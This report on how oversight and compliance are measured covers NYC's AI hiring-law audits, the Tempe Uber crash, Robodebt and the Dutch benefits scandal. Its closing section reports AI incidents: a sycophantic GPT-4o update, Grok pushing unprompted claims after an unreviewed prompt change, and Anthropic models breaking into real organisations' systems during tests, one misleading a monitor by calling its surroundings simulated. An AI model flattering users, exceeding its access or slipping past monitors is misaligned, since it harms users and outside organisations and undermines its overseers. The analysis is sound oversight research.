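Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to under-report conduct that could get them fired, even in an anonymous survey. Researchers on other sensitive subjects sometimes protect respondents further with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Because a "yes" may come from the coin, it doesn't show that the person did what the question asks about. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%.

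This method can't detect breaches by people who don't know that they broke a rule. Training could raise the reported rate by teaching them to recognise a breach. In the Melbourne survey, 63% of employees with AI training reported inappropriate or careless use, compared with 46% of those without, and a difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. Trained employees may behave worse, or they may just be better at noticing what they do.

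Some survey answers match observed behaviour. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. The case confirms that such uploads happen, but it doesn't show how often. Developers also say they put effort into planning, which is consistent with Claude Code's records, where users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts.

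The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interview study rarely watched their agents, which fits less well with Anthropic's view that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent. Experienced users do interrupt more often, but an interruption may mean only that the user noticed something odd after looking away.

What people say and what they do seem to differ most on dangerous commands. Most of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they took more care over risky requests, yet most of the testers in Anthropic's trial approved a clearly dangerous command. The two groups were different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove that the practitioners misjudged themselves. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people how carefully they check and then plant dangerous commands in their work.

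## Audits of whether organisations follow AI rules

Auditors can compare an organisation's documents and behaviour with what a rule requires, whereas surveys show only what employees are willing to admit. The best-studied case is New York City's Local Law 144, which has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. Two groups of researchers have looked for evidence that employers follow the law, and the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, has examined how well the city enforces it.

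### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and they must post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool and what it assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

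The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

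US regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that figure, though the employer may be breaking other discrimination laws. The law relies on publicity. Job seekers can avoid employers with unfair tools, which gives employers a reason to choose fairer ones.

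### Employers judge whether the law covers them

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. Employers using the same tool may therefore differ in whether they need an audit, depending on how they use its output.

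Human oversight can therefore let an employer avoid the audit, if its recruiters treat the tool's score as one factor among several. But a score can influence recruiters more than its official weight suggests. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, participants made the final choice themselves but still adopted the AI's bias. An employer could honestly say that such recruiters make their own decisions.

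The rules also leave much of the audit process unspecified. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, they confirmed audit reports from 14 and notices from 12.

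A missing notice doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use an automated tool, or might have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might also email the notice to candidates, which the law allows. The students couldn't have seen an emailed notice because they didn't apply for any jobs.

Other employers may be breaking the law because they have never heard of it, haven't yet found an auditor or don't want to publish a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have visibly complied, but not those that should have. A missing audit report is slightly stronger evidence of non-compliance than a missing notice, because employers can give notice by email but must post the audit summary online.

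The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them, two supplied audit reports, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Nobody outside these companies could check the answers. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ in, say, warehouses or restaurants.

### What the published audits leave out

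Publishing a bad audit result can cost an organisation more than hiding it. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting all year would be $547,500, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also thought that many tools, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. In the published reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the rule's threshold.

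Gerchick and colleagues searched for well over a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier figure. The 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each, so if every ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the reports would contain at least one such ratio.

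Missing data makes many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20 women instead, the ratio would rise to 1.

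Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the unlikely worst case that all these applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they instead resemble the other applicants in race and sex, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of actual applicants. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, which cannot show how a tool treats people. An audit based on real applicants may pool data from many employers, so a company can post a report that covers few or none of its own applicants.

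### How the city enforced the law

The Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit's methods and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

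The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the company had posted the results. If all 17 were real, the department's reviewers caught about 6% of them. DLA Piper reports that the reviewers hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

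The 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department was therefore checking employers that had made at least some effort to comply, so its review couldn't show how many others were ignoring the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information and complaints line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

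The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical help and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The department could miss widespread non-compliance if most complaints don't reach it and it seldom looks for violations itself.

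Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the department could reduce some of the uncertainty about compliance by asking employers that have posted nothing which tools they use and how.

The department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But in August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still discussed what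 would happen "if" the department carried out the audit's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so they can't comply just by publishing a bad result. Its law also requires them to tell employees when they use AI for the decisions it covers. The state postponed its detailed rules on these notices in June.

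### Governments' lists of their own AI

Public bodies also have trouble establishing which AI tools they use and which rules apply. The Comptroller examined four New York State agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. The examination covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology. None of the agencies had regularly audited its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, a blog post by BABL AI, another company that audits AI.

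The state's AI policy gave agencies little concrete guidance. The Office for the Aging provided an AI companion device to older people without knowing whether the policy covered it. The Department of Motor Vehicles had its own oversight rules but exempted its facial recognition system from review, although the state's guidelines clearly counted such systems as AI.

New York City agencies report their own AI tools for an annual list. A city spokesperson said the March 2026 edition contained a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). This could be because agencies are reporting more fully or using more AI. The record doesn't show what share of their tools is on the list, just as the number of published bias audits doesn't show what share of employers comply.

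The Comptroller recommended improvements to the city's AI governance in 2023. City & State (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried them out by April 2026. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun a process for assessing risks. Some of the assessments were still voluntary, so an agency that expected a bad result could avoid them.

The New York City Council has moved towards independent checks with legislation that creates an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public (*City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). An inspector who can search an agency's contracts and software may find tools that the agency failed to report.

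### Refusal, ignorance, avoidance and symbolic compliance

Organisations may appear equally non-compliant for different reasons, and some may appear compliant despite having done little. The New York cases include four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An employer pays for a bias audit of a covered tool but won't post it | The unpublished audit |
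| Ignorance | An agency doesn't know whether the AI policy covers its companion device | Interviews with the staff responsible |
| Legal avoidance | An employer stops using hiring tools for New York jobs | Records of which tools it uses for which jobs |
| Symbolic compliance | An employer posts an audit that used random scores | The data behind the audit |

Different compliance problems call for different responses. A larger fine might persuade an employer that is withholding an audit to release it, but it won't help an agency that misunderstands the policy. Clearer guidance would help the agency but might show other organisations how to stay outside the rules. Stricter audit standards would address the use of random test data, although they might give more employers a reason to avoid being covered.

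Avoiding a law by legal means can still serve the law's purpose, because an employer that stops using a biased tool removes that source of discrimination. But its recruiters may be just as biased, and Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to publish comparable figures for decisions made without a tool.

The examples are also easier to classify than most cases. The 23 employers that said the law didn't apply could include some that use no tools, some that interpreted the law correctly and some that stretched its meaning. The motor vehicle department may have exempted facial recognition because it misunderstood the guidelines or because it wanted to avoid a review. An auditor would need to see internal emails or interview the people who made the decision, who might not give the real reason.

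### Requiring oversight without evidence that it works

Many governments rely on human oversight to justify using algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, written before the EU adopted its AI Act.

Twenty rules restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argued that an organisation could escape such a rule by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions without examining them. Local Law 144 has a similar weakness, although its test is how much weight the tool's output receives.

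Another 14 emphasised that people could use their discretion. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they decided for themselves how much weight to give it. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. They didn't define it precisely, but suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

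Green concluded from the research available then that people were unlikely to provide reliable protection under any of these policies. He also thought the policies did harm, because they made faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto front-line staff. The later study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues partly supports him, since most judges' overrides did harm, though a few judges' helped. Green acknowledged that the child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County had caught many errors.

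He proposed that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to provide evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. It would publish this justification and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. The agency would have to reject an unsuitable or untrustworthy algorithm even if a person would be checking every decision.

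Green's plan would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas under Local Law 144 outsiders have to look for signs of a violation. But the agency might cite a favourable experiment that used different reviewers and much easier cases. A required report may reveal little when nobody checks its quality, as the published bias audits show. The plan would therefore depend on whether the people who approve the justification can recognise weak evidence and are willing to say no.

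### What documents can reveal about reviewers

Documents are good evidence of some failures. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. Some tables gave selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have skipped the yearly audit, but they may also have stopped using the tool or replaced an old report without leaving a copy.

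None of these documents measures whether reviewers catch errors. A Local Law 144 audit covers the tool's selections or scores, not what recruiters do with them. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it wrongly rejects 40 qualified applicants at each. Recruiters at the first employer reread the rejected applications and reinstate 30 of the 40 applicants, a catch rate of 75%. Recruiters at the second never open the rejected applications, so they catch none of the errors. Both employers could still post the same bias audit.

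A log of overrides would show that the first employer's recruiters intervene more often, but not that they had missed another ten qualified people. An auditor could find that out with a planted-error test, which places fictional qualified applicants among the tool's rejections.

The Comptroller's staff similarly made test calls that should have reached the department, which let them measure how often the complaint system failed. The department's records alone would have shown only that few people complained.

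## Public inquiries into failures of oversight

After a disaster, investigators can often obtain evidence that compliance auditors never see, such as internal emails, video of the reviewer at work and sworn testimony from senior officials. Official investigations have examined how oversight failed in a self-driving test car in Arizona, an Australian welfare scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefits system.

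### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. It also banned phone use and had a camera pointed at her.

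*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), combines the car's data with video and phone records.

| Seconds before impact | The system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
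| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and the system gave the operator no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact.

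The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

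These choices left Vasquez as the last defence. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and the system had prompted her to take over only once in her 39 minutes on the road that night. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had done too little to counter this risk.

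Until autumn 2017, a second person sat beside the driver to record the system's mistakes. Uber then gave this task to the driver, who used a tablet. The company told investigators that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB acknowledged that the tablet made recording easier, but a driver working alone had more to do and no colleague to spot a danger or remind her to watch the road.

Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes the pressure behind the expansion. Former employees recalled leaders telling them to "crush miles", and some heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor. One operator took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Video showed he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he didn't remember doing.

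Uber could have watched videos of its operators regularly but rarely did. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate how common phone use was. The self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

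Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, emailed executives and lawyers to warn that the software was dangerous and that operators were poorly trained, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Wired reports that he also urged Uber to put a second operator back in each car and run far fewer cars. Fortune (2018) quotes his call for "a culture rooted in safety".

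The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB described a loss of vigilance that was bound to happen but still named the person who lost it as the main cause.

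### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple automated rules, not machine learning. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each of them and concealed A$13,000, so the system calculates that she owes money.

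Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records, sometimes from years earlier, and the system used the average if they didn't. The agency had handled about 20,000 cases a year by the old method, and at its peak, Robodebt started about that many in a week. In principle, people could still correct the figures or appeal, but the government had moved the work of checking from trained staff to people who might have lost their payslips or never received the letter.

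The scheme was also illegal. Australian law bases benefits on what people earn in each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary on the financial regulator's website, notes the inquiry's finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income. Lawyers in the social services department had pointed out the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to ministers promised savings of more than A$1 billion but didn't mention the problem. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the practice was unlawful, but officials never asked it to finalise its draft advice.

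The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner hadn't stopped the scheme. It described them as checks that "did not or could not" prevent its continuation. In 2017, for example, a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that income averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case, and the scheme continued.

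Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 to explain why the debts were unreliable. The department referred her complaint to other managers, but the scheme continued. The commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023). *Government's 'anti-welfare' robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice* (Coade, 2023) connects the scandal to a wider failure by public servants to give ministers frank advice.

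The Federal Court ruled in 2019 that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the scheme's victims. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese.

Although Robodebt involved no machine learning, the decisions that made it harmful also arise with AI. An organisation installing an AI system must decide who checks its output, who has to prove an error and how to handle unwelcome legal advice. An AI system's errors may be harder to prove than Robodebt's, because a person may be unable to reconstruct a complex model's score. Under Robodebt, anyone with a tax statement and payslips could show that an averaged figure was wrong. An organisation that ignored errors this easy to prove might find it even easier to ignore an AI system's errors.

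### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For several years it used a model to score the risk that a claim was wrong, and sent the highest-scoring claims to officials for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning and reports that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

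An official in that position lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. She can check the family's documents, but she can't tell whether the score reflects a suspicious payment or something irrelevant. She may also assume that the model has detected something she can't see, and so keep looking until she finds a missing form.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021. A reviewer who didn't know about the indicator could not have objected to it.

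For years, if a family received €10,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid €500 of its own share of the costs, the tax office would demand the whole €10,000 back. It also denied normal repayment plans to parents it considered deliberately or grossly negligent. Families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

The political pressure came partly from news in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had been claiming Dutch benefits fraudulently. Parliament and ministers demanded a tougher approach. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wrongly stopped benefits for a group of families and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

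In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry reached similarly broad conclusions in 2024.

The families in Palmen's memo came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency, not because of their scores from the risk model. Removing the model would have spared some families an investigation, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined others.

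### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a person who had little control over an automated system can take the moral and legal blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on an indirect reading that was misleading. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

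The punishments after the Tempe crash partly fit Elish's idea. In a one-page letter, county prosecutor Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but didn't explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

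Uber settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and laid off its Tempe staff. But the people who removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's braking and left the videos unwatched faced no criminal charges. Wired reports that some employees were surprised that no leaders lost their jobs. A month after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, its self-driving division received a $1 billion investment.

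The idea fits less well on the question of control, because Vasquez could have watched the road even though she couldn't change the software or the staffing. The prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only". An operator whom Uber had fired for taking a photo on duty told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was far worse than his own.

The timing also counts against her. Her phone began streaming the show at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain it. Earlier uneventful trips may have persuaded her that playing a show during a trip was safe. Her lawyers denied that she was watching it. They said it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone.

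There is also a practical argument for holding individuals responsible. Some operators would take less care if they knew that a badly designed job would always protect them from consequences. Blaming Vasquez for watching a show does not reduce Uber's blame for relying on one unsupervised person. The legal response to the Tempe crash is open to criticism mainly because it held only the operator responsible.

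The two benefits scandals fit Elish's idea poorly. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the Australian commissioner condemned "dishonesty and collusion" and referred senior figures for possible civil and criminal proceedings. In the Netherlands, the government fell. But before that, benefit recipients had taken the blame for the errors, though they had even less control over the system than Vasquez had over the car. The authorities treated many of them as cheats.

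### Causes in common and causes that differ

| | Tempe | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on paper | An operator watches the road | Recipients can correct the figures or appeal | An official reviews high-risk claims |
| Main weakness | Nobody made sure that she was watching | Recipients had to disprove an unlawful calculation | The official didn't know the reason for the score |
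| Pressure | To drive more miles | To save money | To crack down on fraud |
| Inside warning | A manager's email | Legal advice before the launch | A legal adviser's memo |

Inattention explains only the Tempe crash. A fully attentive Robodebt officer would still have been applying an unlawful rule, and a Dutch official who studied every document still couldn't have seen the reason for a risk score. After the crash, Uber went back to putting two operators in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. No obvious equivalent of these measures would have made Robodebt's averaging lawful or explained the Dutch scores.

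In all three cases, someone inside the organisation recognised a serious problem and told people with the power to act. The warnings failed because acting on them would have required those people to give up something they wanted. A second operator would have meant fewer cars on the road, and obeying the legal advice would have meant losing expected savings. A better reporting channel might not have helped, since the warnings had already reached the people who could act.

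Uber operators' growing use of phones on uneventful trips is a better example of normalisation of deviance than the company's move to a single operator, which it made in one deliberate decision. Robodebt is not an example, because its central fault was there from the start. Schneider stresses in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the government knew from the beginning that the scheme conflicted with social security law.

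### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries are very good at establishing what happened. The Robodebt commission heard from 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions, and the NTSB could time Vasquez's glances to a tenth of a second. Inquiries are much weaker evidence of how often a practice leads to harm, because governments investigate disasters, not the years in which the same practice harmed nobody.

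Suppose 20 companies ignore a warning like Miller's and one of them has a fatal crash. Investigators examine that company, find the email and conclude that ignoring it contributed to the death. They may be right, but they don't examine the other 19 companies, which also ignored a warning. If one in 20 companies that heeded a warning also had a fatal crash, heeding warnings would have made no measurable difference, and investigators can't find that out by studying a single crash.

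Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Tempe crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Executives reading Miller's email knew less. Miller reported that cars had been damaged nearly every other day that February. But Uber's records for the previous 18 months listed only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. An executive could have found those figures reassuring, especially as the fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The failure to act on the legal advice about Robodebt is harder to excuse in this way, because the advice identified the exact fault before the scheme began.

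The best remedy for these weaknesses would be a comparison with similar organisations that avoided harm. Wired describes one such organisation, Google, which in 2013 let employees test self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. Instead, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no human backup. It had much the same problem as Uber, noticed it and stopped before anyone died. But Google differed from Uber in many other ways, and its testers were commuters rather than full-time operators, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

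Changes made after a disaster are also hard to evaluate. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had added a second operator, turned the Volvo's automatic braking back on, rewritten parts of its software and created a safety department. It had also cut its top speed from 45 to 25 mph and limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The slower speed alone might explain an absence of deaths on that loop.

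## Incident reports from AI developers and evaluators

AI developers also publish accounts of their own failures. Most of these failures did far less harm than the disasters that governments investigate, and a company may report one within days, while staff still remember what they decided and why. The reports can show how companies handle warnings when nobody has died. But the company chooses which incidents to report, collects the evidence and writes the conclusions.

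### Testers' doubts about a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI ran automated tests, had in-house experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users to see how they reacted. Safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users. None of the tests used in the release decision measured flattery.

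OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the users liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's impressions against the good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

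The user trial was a poor test for flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable, and then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that has learned to please its raters will tend to do well in such a trial. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage flattery, but they did not have the power to stop the release.

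OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user figures look good. The value of this rule depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which the company's account doesn't cover. If testers have doubts about nearly every update, either the rule will block most releases or managers will learn to ignore it. OpenAI could measure how often this happens by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with what users later report.

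### A prompt change that bypassed review

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement on X, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

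xAI's reviewers never saw the change, so paying closer attention wouldn't have helped. At OpenAI, the reviewers had at least a vague sense of the problem, but the company overruled them. In its statement, xAI described the change as a violation of internal policies, but it had built a system that let changes to a public chatbot's instructions take effect without review. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check for strange instructions, but they still have to trust that the published version is the one in use.

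### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reports.

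In a longer account in September, Anthropic described seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turns in between, so nobody could approve or refuse each step. Human oversight depended on people setting up the environment correctly beforehand and examining the records afterwards, and both went wrong.

Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

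The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 153,000 hours, or some 85 years of full-time work, so people could read only a small sample.

An AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents. One, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this as true. The company's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

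The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

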